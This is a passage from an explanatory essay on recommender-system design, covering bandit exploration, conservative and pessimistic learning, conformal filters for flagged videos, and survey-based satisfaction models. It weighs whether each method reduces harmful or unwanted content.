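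Both systems choose pictures for videos or games, and Google's runs after the videos are ranked, so neither directly changes which videos or games people see. Meta has tested exploration of topics. In *Evaluating Online Bandit Exploration In Large-Scale Recommender System*, Guo, Naeff and colleagues (2023) added a bonus of γ√(ln N / N<sub>a</sub>) to each video's ranking score, where N is the number of recommendations the user has received and N<sub>a</sub> is the number on that video's topic. In one of their examples, a user has clicked on 99 of 100 football videos and 1 of 3 romantic ones. With γ = 1 and click rates as the scores, football gets 0.99 + 0.22 = 1.21 and romance gets 0.33 + 1.24 = 1.57, so the next video is romantic.

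The bonus raised plays of short videos by around 0.5%. For the first three weeks, both groups shared a ranking model trained on everyone's data, so the control group benefited from what the test group's exploration revealed, and the test group's lead shrank. The lead grew again when each group got a model trained only on its own data. The test group's skip rate rose for a while, which Guo and colleagues attribute to users swiping past unfamiliar topics, but it ended level with the control group's.

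### The feedback loop as a data problem

The best argument for exploration is that a feed trains on reactions to its own choices. If a system shows mostly sports articles, its next training set will contain mostly the same, and the next model will learn little about entertainment. Zeldes, Theodorakis and colleagues (2018) use this example in *Deep density networks and uncertainty in recommender systems* to explain exploration at Taboola, a company that places recommended links under articles on other websites. They also found that adding one BMW advertisement to the training data and retraining the model reduced its uncertainty about other car advertisements, so a little new data can help with a whole category.

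Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, ran the most thorough live tests, also on a short-video platform that serves billions of users. Their first test reserved some slots for new and little-seen videos. An ordinary experiment would have missed the benefit, because a video that exploration makes popular can also appear in the control group's feeds. The researchers therefore divided the videos as well as the users, so that each group of users saw only its own set of videos.

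Once a video had collected enough positive interactions, it lost its reserved slots and had to compete normally. In the exploring group, 119% more videos earned over 100 further positive interactions within a week. Over three months, 54% more earned over 10 million, so the videos discovered through the reserved slots included hits as well as minor successes.

To test whether a wider selection matters to viewers, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The number of "satisfied daily active users" fell, and the loss grew over time. This measure uses a model that predicts answers to satisfaction surveys, so it is closer to welfare than watch time is.

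Their last test applied Thompson sampling to the ranking itself, replacing each video's predicted chance of being watched to the end with a random draw from its posterior. Over six weeks, users responded positively to 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied users rose. This is the best live evidence that exploration can help people as well as raise engagement. But the second measure counts people with satisfying interactions, so it could rise even if some of the newly discovered videos did harm.

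More recent systems explore selectively. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026) describes how the shopping app Taobao recovers items that its models scored highly but never showed. It reports that 86% of the content this adds comes from "discovery" categories, 13.9 times the platform's average, and that people view it properly about as often as other content.

More exploration isn't always better. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) reports that, on data from a film-rating site and a music service, the benefit often shrank, became unstable or turned negative as exploration increased, and that the turning point varied between recommendation models. Who controls the exploration also matters. *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023) describes a field experiment on a film site in which people were more satisfied when they could browse a broader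 range of recommendations themselves.

Exploration also may not stop a feed from narrowing. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues simulated a user whose interest in most items shifts a little after each click or non-click. The system had 100 items and showed five at a time. Both Thompson sampling and an upper-confidence algorithm soon narrowed to the five items whose appeal grew fastest. A system that knew the user's interests perfectly narrowed even faster, so missing data could not be the whole cause. Random selection pushed interests to extremes most slowly, and steadily adding new items also helped.

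### Finding the few who would love something

A feed can also miss items that most people dislike but a few people would love. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) built a model in which exploring for such items greatly raises average welfare with almost no loss of engagement.

In each round, a platform recommends two items, and the user takes one of them or does something else. Each option's value is a base value plus random noise that averages zero. Doing something else has a base value of 0. In the main calculations, popular items have a base value of 1 for everyone. Niche items have a base value of (1 − p)/p for a fraction p of users and −1 for everyone else, so their average base value across users is 0. For example, if one user in 1,000 is a fan of a niche item, its base value for that user is 999.

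The user takes the option with the highest value after noise is added. Under the assumed noise distribution, the probability of taking an option with base value V is e<sup>V</sup> divided by the sum of e<sup>V</sup> over all three options. A user offered two popular items therefore takes one 2e/(1 + 2e) = 84% of the time. If a niche item replaces one of them, a user who is not a fan takes one of the two only 76% of the time. Engagement measures only whether the user took an item, so an item worth 999 counts the same as an item worth 1.

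When fans are rare enough, a platform maximises engagement by showing two popular items forever, so it never finds out who the fans are. A mixed pair would lose a little engagement with almost everyone, and the extra engagement from the few fans would not make up for it.

The alternative policy is called PEAR, short for "posterior-based exploration-driven adaptive recommendations". It works as follows:

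1. The platform starts by believing that each user is a fan with probability p.
2. It shows one popular and one niche item.
3. It raises the probability if the user takes the niche item and lowers it otherwise, using Bayes' rule.
4. It keeps showing the mixed pair while the probability is at least p, and switches permanently to two popular items once it falls below p.

Fans take the niche item practically every time, while other users take it 9% of the time, so the first time a user takes anything else, the platform can be almost certain that the user is not a fan. Users who are not fans therefore see the mixed pair for only about 1.1 rounds on average.

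The results depend on how much the platform cares about the future. Its discount factor δ is the weight of each round relative to the one before. At 0 only the first round counts, while at 0.99 each round counts 1% less than the previous one. In the limit where fans are very rare, PEAR compares with the always-popular policy as follows:

| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in average utility |
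| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

At a discount factor of 0.99, a platform could raise average utility by half while losing about one engagement in 800. Besbes and colleagues find a similar pattern in simulations where the platform doesn't know the values in advance, as long as few enough people strongly like niche items. In those simulations, the platform shows mixed pairs for a fixed number of rounds, then shows only the type the user chose more often.

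Their formulas imply that fans account for the whole average gain, while everyone else loses about 0.3% because of the brief trial. With one fan per 1,000 users, the fan's utility rises more than 500-fold. The formulas also imply that, at this discount factor, PEAR would beat the always-popular policy even on engagement if fans made up more than about 0.6% of users, so engagement and utility conflict only when fans are rarer than that.

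The result depends on the assumption that **users choose what is best for them**, so their choices reveal their welfare. In this model, engagement can be the same for a good item and a wonderful one, but nobody chooses an item that leaves them worse off than the alternatives.

Suppose instead that the niche items are extreme dieting videos, which one viewer in 1,000 can't resist but regrets watching, like users acting on impulse in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. These viewers would choose the niche item every time, just as the fans do. PEAR would identify them after a few rounds and keep showing them dieting videos forever, while the always-popular policy would never have shown them any. The choices are the same in both cases, so the platform can't tell from choices alone which case it is in, however much it explores.

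### When clicks are the reward

The same problem affects any bandit that treats engagement as the reward. The angry post from the previous section has a corrected value of −0.5 units of welfare per engagement. Suppose 30% of viewers engage with the cooking video and gain 1 unit each. Per 100 showings, the cooking video produces 30 engagements and 30 units of welfare, while the angry post produces 40 engagements and −20 units.

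Suppose the angry post is new and gets five trial showings. There is about one chance in three that at most one viewer engages. If exactly one does, and both counts started at 1, the post's estimated rate is 2/7, or 29%. A greedy feed that has already measured the cooking video's rate at 30% would never show the post again. Thompson sampling would still pick the post for the next showing about 42% of the time, and its estimate would eventually approach the post's true rate of 40%. Its regret in engagement would then hardly grow, but its regret in welfare would grow by half a unit with every further showing, or 5,000 units over 10,000 showings.

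If the reward reliably measured welfare, the same algorithm would settle on the cooking video. Exploration helps a feed find whatever it rewards. It can correct a lack of data, which in this example was protecting people, but it can't correct the wrong objective.

The rewards used in deployed systems are usually better than bare clicks. Google's thumbnail system requires more than an accidental tap to count a reward, and it screens frames for safety before the bandit chooses among them. But a reward for sustained viewing would still favour a post that holds people's attention by upsetting them.

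Another concern is that an optimism bonus favours the items whose effects are least known. Taboola's exploratory score adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the predicted click rate, which favours headlines with words the system has never recommended before. It also favours headlines with widely varying click rates, even where more data would not reduce the variation. Su and colleagues found that their model was most uncertain about new and less popular videos. An hour-old rumour is both, and fact-checkers have had little time to check it. A bonus would show it more often at this stage, whether the uncertainty was about its appeal or its harm.

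However, most new and obscure items are harmless, and some displace popular harmful ones. In the hostile-post example, random exploration lowered amplification because the day's posts as a whole were less hostile than the ranked feed. A platform that screens items before showing them could keep that benefit and avoid some of the risk.

### Who bears the cost of the trial

When a feed tests an item, the drawbacks fall on the people who see it, while most of the benefit goes to later viewers and the item's creator. For thumbnails, the drawbacks are small. In Roblox's test, giving new thumbnails an initial 3% chance of being shown identified winners as often as giving them 10%. The company launched the 10% version, partly because it settled faster and partly because game developers could see the trial on their dashboards.

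Exploration can do much more damage when the content might be harmful. Suppose a platform gives 100 trial views to each of 100,000 new videos a day, and 1% of the videos harm the people who watch them. The trials would cause 100,000 harmful views a day. They could still prevent more harm than they cause, but only if the feed recorded the harm and then kept those videos from reaching millions of people.

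Rare harms are hard to detect from trial views. If 2 viewers in 10,000 report a post, the first report comes after 5,000 showings on average. If 30,000 showings cause no serious harm, the platform can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate of serious harm is below about 1 in 10,000. Human reviewers or a small survey could often give a warning after far fewer people had seen the post. Trial views also don't measure harm to people who never see the post, such as the target of a false rumour.

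Researchers recognised early that some moments are worse than others for experiments. Bouneffouf (2014), in *R-UCB*, proposed a mobile recommender that sets its rate of random exploration by how risky the user's situation is:

ε = ε<sub>max</sub> − R × (ε<sub>max</sub> − ε<sub>min</sub>)

Here R is a risk level between 0 and 1, based on the user's location, the time, the people nearby and past click rates in similar situations. If exploration can range from 2% to 20%, a situation halfway up the risk scale gets 11%. Bouneffouf was mainly concerned about wasting people's time with irrelevant documents. A feed could use the same rule to explore less with teenagers or late at night, if it had a sensible measure of risk. Conservative bandits, which limit how much reward a system may lose by exploring, address a related problem.

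Few studies measure whether exploration shows people more harmful content. The tests at Google, Meta and Roblox focused on plays, skips, predicted satisfaction and wasted showings. *NEXT* (2026) comes closest. It tests a system that uses a vision-language model to find less obvious videos, on a platform with about 100 million users. Watch time rose by 0.53% and the number of different videos people saw rose by 0.51%, while negative feedback and safety measures did not worsen by a statistically significant amount. That is mildly reassuring, but a harm that affects few viewers could grow considerably without producing a significant change.

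Outsiders struggle even to tell which items are exploratory. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) labels each video in a user's history as exploration or as exploitation of known interests. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) used test accounts that liked videos and found strong exploration at first and strong exploitation after about 1,000 videos, though the web version of TikTok may have ignored the likes. Neither study labels the exploratory videos as harmful or harmless.

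A platform could answer this question using Meta's two-stage design. Independent raters would label a random sample of exploratory and ordinary items. The platform would then compare harmful exposure between the two groups of users, first while they share a ranking model and again after each group's model has trained on its own data. The first comparison would mainly measure harm from the exploratory items themselves, and the second would also include the effect of training on the data they produced.

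## Do cautious recommenders show people less unwanted content?

A recommender that explores shows people items it has little data on. A cautious one holds those items back, or shows something familiar, until it has better evidence. Engineers have built caution into recommenders as a limit on how much reward a learning system may lose, as a penalty on uncertain items, and as a filter with a guaranteed error rate. Each method limits a measured quantity, so its effect on unwanted content depends on which quantity is measured.

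### Limiting what a learning system may lose

Bandit algorithms lose the most reward early on, when they know the least. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine the manager of a company called Zonlex, who wants a bandit to choose the content of the company's landing page. Each click brings in a little money, and the company can't afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any time. Their constraint compares the algorithm with a default option whose average reward, μ<sub>0</sub>, the company already knows:

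μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α) × μ<sub>0</sub> × t, for every t

Here μ(s) is the average reward of the option shown in round s, and α is the fraction the company is willing to lose (0.1 for Zonlex).

The left side minus the right side is the margin of engagement the system can risk on experiments. Suppose the default gets 0.30 engagements per showing. The floor is then 0.27, so every showing of the default adds 0.03 to the margin. An untested item might get no engagement, which would use up 0.27, so the system has to show the default nine times before it can try the new item once. Once the data make it almost certain that the new item gets at least 0.20, a trial uses up only 0.07.

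The algorithm, Conservative UCB, repeats three steps:

1. It finds the option with the highest upper confidence bound, as an ordinary bandit would.
2. It calculates the lowest plausible budget after showing that option.
3. It shows the option if that budget is at least zero, and the default otherwise.

Wu and colleagues prove that alternating between saving up a budget and exploring only adds to the regret, while the simpler method of saving up a large budget first and then exploring freely multiplies it.

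Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, extend the idea to personalised choices. Their baseline is a company's whole current strategy, which may pick a different item for each person. The algorithm checks the constraint under the worst reward model consistent with the data. They prove that this caution adds only a fixed amount of regret, however long the system runs. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) shows that simple changes to the check can improve performance.

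If the reward is engagement, all of these guarantees protect engagement. Suppose a feed always shows the angry post from the earlier examples. 40% of viewers engage with it, and it lowers their welfare by an average of 0.2 units per showing. The platform learns that the cooking video would be better for people, with 30% engagement and an average gain of 0.3 units per showing. With α = 0.1, the feed must keep at least 36 engagements per 100 showings, so it can show the cooking video at most 40 times. The other 60 showings still go to the angry post, and average welfare is zero, compared with 0.3 if the feed switched completely. A complete switch needs α = 0.25, and an algorithm that maximises engagement would not switch at all.

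The constraint therefore preserves much of whatever the old feed amplified. A different reward would make it more useful, but it works poorly when harms are rare. Suppose the reward is 1 whenever a viewer does not report a post, and the old feed gets 2 reports per 10,000 showings. Its average reward is 0.9998. An α of 0.1 would let the new feed's average fall to about 0.90, or one report per ten showings. To keep reports from more than doubling, the platform would have to set α at about 0.0002. If the system had to assume that viewers might report an untested post every time, it would then need about 5,000 ordinary showings before it could show one such post once.

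### Pessimism about old records

Platforms also choose new ranking rules by testing them on records from the old feed, which is called off-policy learning. If the old feed showed a post on one visit in 100 and a proposed feed would show it every time, each record of that post counts 100 times in the estimate. A few lucky clicks can then make a poor rule look excellent. When staff compare thousands of rules and choose the one with the highest estimate, that estimate is often much too high, as in the optimizer's curse.

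*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) reviews the pessimistic remedy, which is to pick the rule with the highest *lower* confidence bound. Suppose one video got 3,000 engagements from 10,000 showings and another got 5 from 10. Subtracting two standard errors gives 0.29 for the first and 0.18 for the second, so this method picks the first despite its lower raw rate. A bandit would add the two standard errors instead and try the second. Optimism makes sense for a bandit because the next few showings will correct a mistake, but a system that learns only from old records gets no new feedback to correct it.

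Cautious recommendation has a good theoretical basis. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) notes that pessimism avoids the optimizer's curse and does best when the value of the best choice is easy to predict. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) proves a similar result for measures of risk as well as averages. The possible loss depends on how well the records cover the best policy, not on errors about other policies. Pessimism therefore works well if the old feed often showed good items. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (2022) also assumes that good items were shown often, and adds that lower bounds may not help if the estimates are poor everywhere.

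That assumption is a problem for reducing harmful amplification. The old feed has shown the angry post more than almost anything else, so after 10,000 showings its lower bound is still 0.39, above the cooking video's 0.29.

A more promising version applies pessimism to the weights in the ranking score. *Multi-Objective Recommendation* (2024) chooses the weights on signals such as clicks, shares and viewing time that give the best lower bound on a "North Star" reward. This addresses doubt about how much a reply should count. If there isn't enough evidence in the records that a higher weight on replies improves the North Star, the pessimistic choice is to leave that weight alone. But the paper's examples of a North Star are long-term user retention and growth. Retention is probably a better guide to welfare than clicks, since people sometimes leave a service that makes them miserable, but they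 can also keep using a service they wish they used less.

### Penalties on uncertain items

*Multi-Objective Ranking for Live-Streaming* (Gu, Mendoza-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Twitch that optimises ranking scores differently at each stage of a viewer's time with the service. Viewers may watch a channel for weeks before they follow or subscribe to it, so the system also combines a model of immediate reactions with a model of delayed ones. Predicting the related outcomes together reduced the number of model parameters by 41.9%. Gu and colleagues present the system as a way to balance several business objectives, and success on those would not show that viewers saw less content they regretted.

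A platform could vary its caution between users in the same way. It could penalise uncertain items for occasional viewers, who may not come back after a bad recommendation, and give those items a bonus for regulars, who will probably stay and provide useful data.

Taobao's method for recovering unseen items produces a similar split without a penalty. *From Waste to Discovery* reports that the share of discovery content rose by 8.91 percentage points for the most active users and did not rise for the least active. For active users, the app accumulates many high-scoring items that it never had room to show, so the method has more to recover. Taobao serves the least active users through separate channels because it considers keeping them satisfied more important than showing them new categories.

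In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people acting on impulse can have the longest sessions, so heavy use does not always mean that someone can tolerate more risk. A feed that is cautious only with occasional users would show these impulsive users the most uncertain content.

A uniform penalty on uncertainty would protect them, but it might fall on the wrong items. At YouTube Music, *Breaking the Loop* (2026) found that the model's uncertainty was concentrated on items with little interaction history, mostly new releases. Adding a bonus for uncertainty increased engagement with new releases more than any other method in the comparison, without reducing engagement on the home page. A penalty would presumably push new releases down. On a social feed, it would slow the spread of an hour-old rumour, but also of nearly every other new post.

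A recommender can target harmful content more selectively when it has information about the harm itself. *CoSimRec* (2026) simulates feeds that learn from their own recommendations and include some content from a coordinated campaign. On news data, the feedback loop raised the campaign's measured exposure by 0.084. Giving the ranking model information about which items were risky lowered that exposure by 0.045, about half the increase. On music data, the increase was much larger, and the same information removed only about a sixth of it.

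Another test in the same simulation replaced the simulated users' responses with a well-calibrated click model (expected calibration error of only 0.08 percentage points) fitted to real news data. The campaign's extra exposure rose from 0.085 to 0.102. The test shows that a feed can amplify a campaign even when people click on it at realistic rates. It doesn't show that calibration makes feeds worse, because the calibrated model stood in for the users, not the feed.

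### Caution about ratings

Risk aversion helps more clearly when the system predicts something closer to welfare than clicks are. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) tests risk aversion on MovieLens film ratings. Recommending a film is worth its star rating minus three, so a one-star film is worth −2 and a five-star film +2. Not recommending it is worth 0.

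Their method first finds a set of ratings that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It then picks the action whose worst outcome within that set is least bad. Suppose a film has a 60% chance of five stars, 25% of four, 5% of two and 10% of one. Recommending it has an expected value of 1.2, so a system that maximises the average would recommend it. But a set that contains the true rating 95% of the time has to include one star, where the recommendation is worth −2, so the cautious system leaves the film out.

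Compared with a system that maximised average value, the cautious one made 75% fewer recommendations of films the user would rate one or two stars, but its average value was 15% lower. The comparison system already used calibrated predictions, so the drop in low-rated recommendations came from avoiding risk and not from better probabilities.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a bad film does. If −2 is the right value for a one-star film, the cautious system left people worse off overall. If the harm is much greater, an ordinary system with the correct value in its formula would also recommend fewer bad films. Caution could then be useful to a platform that doubts its own estimate of the harm, because it partly substitutes for knowing the correct value.

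### Withholding doubtful recommendations

In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) use a simulation in which the designer can see everyone's welfare. The 250 residents of a grid-shaped city commute to work and then choose a leisure trip, such as a visit to a café or museum. Each trip's value, or net utility, is the enjoyment of the activity minus the burden of getting there. The standard recommender relies mainly on signals such as ratings, reviews, popularity and distance, and learns a little about each person from feedback.

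The simulation adds two filters to this recommender. The probability filter allows a trip only if

P(net utility ≥ 0) = Φ((estimated benefit − estimated travel cost) / σ)

exceeds a threshold. Here Φ is the bell-curve probability of falling below a given number of standard deviations, and σ measures uncertainty about the user. It falls from 1 after the first piece of feedback to a minimum of 0.15. The regret filter allows a trip only if its estimated value is close enough to that of the best candidate. If no trip passes, the system recommends nothing and the resident chooses alone. The simulation trains each system for 59 days and measures the results on the 60th.

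For each system, Uğurel and Yabe compare the recommended trips with the ones the same residents would have made without a recommender. An "oracle" that has access to everyone's true preferences gives a rough idea of the best possible result.

| System | Average trip value | Recommendations withheld | Residents worse off | Residents better off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.089 | 33% | 39.7% | 43.8% |
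| Probability filter, threshold 0.3 | 0.214 | 56% | 31.4% | 50.4% |
| Probability filter, threshold 0.6 | 0.231 | 62% | 32.2% | 51.0% |
| Regret filter | 0.242 | 45% | 31.3% | 51.8% |
| Oracle | 0.377 | 41% | 27.8% | 53.4% |

The standard recommender harmed nearly as many people as it helped. Filtering reduced the share of people harmed by about a fifth, roughly 70% of the reduction the oracle achieved. The oracle still harmed 27.8% of people because it didn't account for road congestion or for the trip each person would otherwise have made.

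The improvement does not seem to come from caution under uncertainty, because this filter is less strict when uncertainty is higher. Its threshold of 0.3 lets through trips that are more likely than not to leave the person worse off, since the estimated net value only has to exceed −0.52σ. A trip with an estimated value of −0.5 passes for a new user with σ = 1, but not for a well-known user with σ = 0.15, whose cut-off is about −0.08.

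At 0.6, greater doubt does make the filter stricter, but the harmed share was slightly higher than at 0.3. The regret filter, whose formula has no uncertainty term, did at least as well as the filter at either setting. All three filters subtract the full cost of travel, while the standard recommender at most favours nearby places. Much of the benefit probably came from this better objective.

Too much caution also removed the benefits. At a probability threshold of 0.9 or above, the system withheld every recommendation, so residents chose alone again. The result may not carry over well to feeds, because the residents are synthetic and a bad trip wastes far more time than a bad post. Still, few studies can separate the effect of doubt from that of the system's objective, and in this one the objective seems to matter more.

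### Conformal risk control

A penalty or a threshold reduces risk by an unknown amount. Conformal risk control instead sets a filter's threshold, λ, so that the expected rate of a chosen error stays below a stated limit. A higher λ removes more items. The method needs a held-out sample of users and a loss for each user, such as the fraction of their recommended list that they flagged as unwanted.

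Let L<sub>i</sub>(λ) be the loss of user i at threshold λ, R(λ) the average loss of the n held-out users, and α the limit. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the rule is to pick the lowest λ for which

(n / (n + 1)) × R(λ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

By the theorem, the next user's expected loss is then at most α. This holds if the loss never rises as λ rises, the strictest threshold meets the limit, and the users are exchangeable, meaning that the next user could equally well have been any of the held-out ones.

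The proof starts with a platform that also knows the next user's loss and picks the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 users is at most α. The next user is equally likely to be any of them, so that user's expected loss is also at most α. A real platform doesn't know the next user's loss, so the rule uses the worst possible value, 1. This can only raise the threshold, which can only lower the loss, so the bound still holds.

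With 999 held-out users and a limit of 1%, R(λ) can be at most 0.90%. If users flag 1.2% of the list at a threshold of 0.4, 0.88% at a threshold of 0.5, and 0.4% at a threshold of 0.6, the platform picks 0.5, the lowest threshold that meets the limit. With only 99 users, the extra term uses up the entire 1%, so the platform needs a threshold at which nobody in the sample flags anything. To promise a rate of 1 in 10,000, a platform needs at least 9,999 held-out users, even if none of them flags an item.

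The guarantee holds even if the prediction model is poor, but a poor model removes more harmless items to meet the limit.

The guarantee assumes that a stricter filter never increases the loss, but it can. If a list of 20 contains one flagged video, the loss is 5%. If the filter removes ten harmless videos and keeps the flagged one, the loss rises to 10%. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) explains one fix, which is to give each threshold the highest loss that occurs at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but can remove more items than necessary. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) takes another approach, based on how much the chosen setting would change if one data point were missing.

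Most conformal work on recommendation has not aimed to reduce unwanted content. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) uses conformal methods to keep near-optimal items, control list length and broaden exposure. *Efficient Conformal Calibration for Paired Recommendation Decisions* (2026) describes other work that limits the risk of missing relevant items, while its own method limits the average size of a decision's downside.

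### Flagged videos on Kuaishou

In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) ran the main test on unwanted content, using a month of 2022 data on 27,000 Kuaishou users. They counted a video as unwanted if the user pressed "Do not recommend" or "Report".

Only 29% of users pressed either button even once. The analysis covers 7,601 of those users, who watched an average of 7,417 videos each. Of these users, 60% flagged fewer than one video in 1,000, and over 95% flagged fewer than one in 100. The other 296 users, about 1% of the original sample, flagged at least one in 100.

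Watch time did little to fill the gap. De Toni and colleagues found that the share of each video people watched had the same distribution for flagged and unflagged videos. In both groups, people skipped many videos almost at once, and there was a second peak at full length. Kuaishou also sometimes showed people videos they had already flagged, which happened to about 8% of the users studied.

**Removing videos.** The simplest filter removes every video whose score falls below the threshold. This can fail, as in the paper's small example of four videos, where the model gives a score of 5 to the one the user will flag and 1 to the rest. Raising the threshold removes the three harmless videos first, so only an empty list can keep the flagged share below 10%.

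**Replacing videos.** The alternative fills the gaps with videos the user has already seen and did not flag. Its steps are:

1. Calculate the threshold from held-out data.
2. Remove new videos that score below it.
3. Add old videos that the user did not flag and watched for more than a minimum share of their length.
4. Rank everything by watch time and show the top 20.

The researchers tested both methods on 5,657 users and about 118,000 videos, with four different scoring models. In the main tests, the share of flagged videos stayed at or below the limit for every model. Removal often cut more videos than necessary, and ranking quality fell sharply as the limit tightened because fewer videos were left. Replacement reduced ranking quality less. Both methods lost relevant new videos. When the limit was zero, the system had to remove or replace the whole list.

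The guarantee failed when the researchers used old videos without checking how long people had watched them. People sometimes skip a video the first time and flag it the second. Only 0.11% of repeated videos followed this pattern, but that was enough to push the flagged share above the limit. On average, users had watched these videos for half a second the first time and nearly 11 seconds the second. Requiring any watch time on the first viewing brought the flagged share back under the limit. Requiring users to have watched half or all of the video made the pool safer but smaller, so the lists became shorter.

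Two of the four scoring models learned from flags as well as positive reactions. Surprisingly, these two had to replace more videos than the other two to reach the same limit. De Toni and colleagues suggest that there were too few flags to learn from.

### What the guarantee covers

The theorem limits an average over users. If 90% of people flag 0.2% of their recommendations and the other 10% flag 8.2%, the average is 1%, so the platform meets a 1% limit. On Kuaishou, a single threshold reduced unwanted content more for people who rarely flagged videos than for those who flagged more. The people who flagged more had a disproportionate influence on the threshold, which made the filter stricter than necessary for everyone else.

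De Toni and colleagues suggest calibrating a threshold for each person who has enough data. This is difficult when flags are so rare. The median user watched 4,623 videos in the month, or about 231 lists of 20. If each list counts as one observation, the lowest limit the rule can guarantee is 1/232, or 0.43%. Even without a filter, most of the users studied flagged less than 0.1% of what they saw.

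The guarantee also requires stable data. A threshold calibrated in a quiet week may be too low during a riot, when the posts and people's reactions to them change. The filter changes the data as well, because people can't flag videos they no longer see. Platforms can recalibrate regularly, but the new threshold always depends on data from before the latest change. *Decision4Rec* (2026), a system that can decline to recommend when it is unsure, deals with this by measuring how often its conformal sets contain the right item instead of relying on the theorem alone.

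The largest gap is between the content people flag and the content they don't want. Flagging a video on Kuaishou takes several steps, so many people swipe on instead. If viewers flag one in 20 of the videos they would rather not have seen, a 0.1% limit on flagged videos allows 2% of the list to be unwanted. A platform could correct for this if it knew the ratio, for instance from surveys, but the ratio probably differs between people and types of content.

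Some harmful content will almost never attract flags. The viewers in the earlier example who can't resist extreme dieting videos would watch them to the end, and may regret them later without reporting any. The replacement method would then treat those videos as safe and could use them to fill gaps in the feed.

Even so, a filter of this kind improves the feed by giving negative feedback priority over engagement, which better predictions alone do not do. In X's formula, a high chance of replies can make up for a high chance of "not interested", as it did for the angry political post in the first section. A filter that removed every post with more than a 0.3% chance of "not interested" would have excluded that post, however much the predicted replies added to its score. The conformal calculation determines how strict the filter must be to meet a guarantee about flags.

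## Can surveys show a platform where engagement misleads it?

Flags come only from people annoyed enough to look for the button. A survey lets the platform choose which videos to ask about and reach people who would never have flagged anything. Survey answers are the closest thing most platforms have to direct evidence about users' welfare, and several large video services now train their ranking models on them.

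### From a few answers to a score for every video

*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) describes how a large recommender at Google uses surveys. The system picks an item that a person has recently engaged with and asks for a rating, for example from one to five. People answer about 2% of these surveys. A neural network learns to predict the rating from features of the user (such as favourite topics), the item (such as its age and popularity) and the context (such as the device and time of day). It can then estimate a rating for any user and any item, including the great majority of pairs that no survey covered. The feed combines this estimate with its engagement predictions.

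TikTok adds predicted survey answers to its ranking score in the same way as predicted likes or shares, each with its own weight. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) describe two surveys in *USM*. In one, users say whether they liked the video. In the other, they say whether it is suitable for TikTok, and those who answer "no" or "only for 18+" pick a reason, such as sexual, hateful or violent content. The second survey lets viewers object on other people's behalf, so it can pick up some harm to third parties that a satisfaction survey misses. After TikTok launched the model, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and "inappropriate" answers by 2.06%.

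Facebook asks users a narrower question, how well a video matches their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a small extra layer that predicts the answer, mostly from the main model's existing predictions of user behaviour. In a test on over 10 million users, low ratings fell by 6.84% and engagement rose by 5.2%.

### Who answers

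In Google's data, people were more likely to answer surveys when they were more satisfied, so a model trained on the raw answers would overestimate satisfaction. Christakopoulou and colleagues correct for this with inverse propensity weighting, which divides each answer's weight by the estimated probability of getting it. Answers from groups that rarely respond therefore count more, to make up for the people in those groups who didn't answer.

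Suppose a platform surveys 5,000 fans of a genre, 90% of whom are satisfied, and 5,000 casual viewers, 50% of whom are satisfied. The true satisfaction rate is 70%. If 3% of the fans and 1% of the casual viewers respond, 160 of the 200 answers are positive, or 80%. Weighting each fan's answer by 1/0.03 and each casual viewer's by 1/0.01 brings the estimate back to 70%.

Google's network has a second output that estimates these probabilities from who responded and who didn't. Very large weights make training unstable, so the researchers cap them, which leaves some of the bias in place. With a cap of 60, the estimate in the example would be 75%. In a live test, the corrected model led to less unsatisfying engagement than the uncorrected one. The drop was largest among people who rarely respond, but in the group that responds most, it rose slightly.

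The correction only handles differences that the features capture. Suppose half of the casual viewers are satisfied, and 1.5% of them respond, but only 0.5% of the dissatisfied viewers do. The group's overall response rate is still 1%, so every answer still gets a weight of 100, and the group's estimated satisfaction is 75% instead of 50%. The platform can't detect this error from its survey data because it doesn't know how satisfied the non-respondents were.

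TikTok's results show how large the problem can be. Yu and colleagues found that, in the quarter of surveys least likely to be answered, the uncorrected model's average prediction for the sexual content question was 26% of the rate people reported. Weighting raised this to 54%. In the next least likely quarter, weighting overcorrected, raising the figure from 37% to 125%.

In live tests, the weighting reduced "inappropriate" answers by 3.53%, so better calibration did coincide with less unwanted content here. The corrected model also became better at telling acceptable videos from unacceptable ones, which may explain part of the reduction. The model predicted survey answers, which gave TikTok information it could not have gotten by calibrating a click model more carefully.

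### Inferring value from behaviour

A platform can also treat value as a latent variable, something that can't be observed directly but affects several things that can. Social scientists measure personality and political ideology this way. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, applied the idea to Twitter's notifications. Their model treats each notification as either having value for the user or not, and estimates the probability that it does from what the user did with it.

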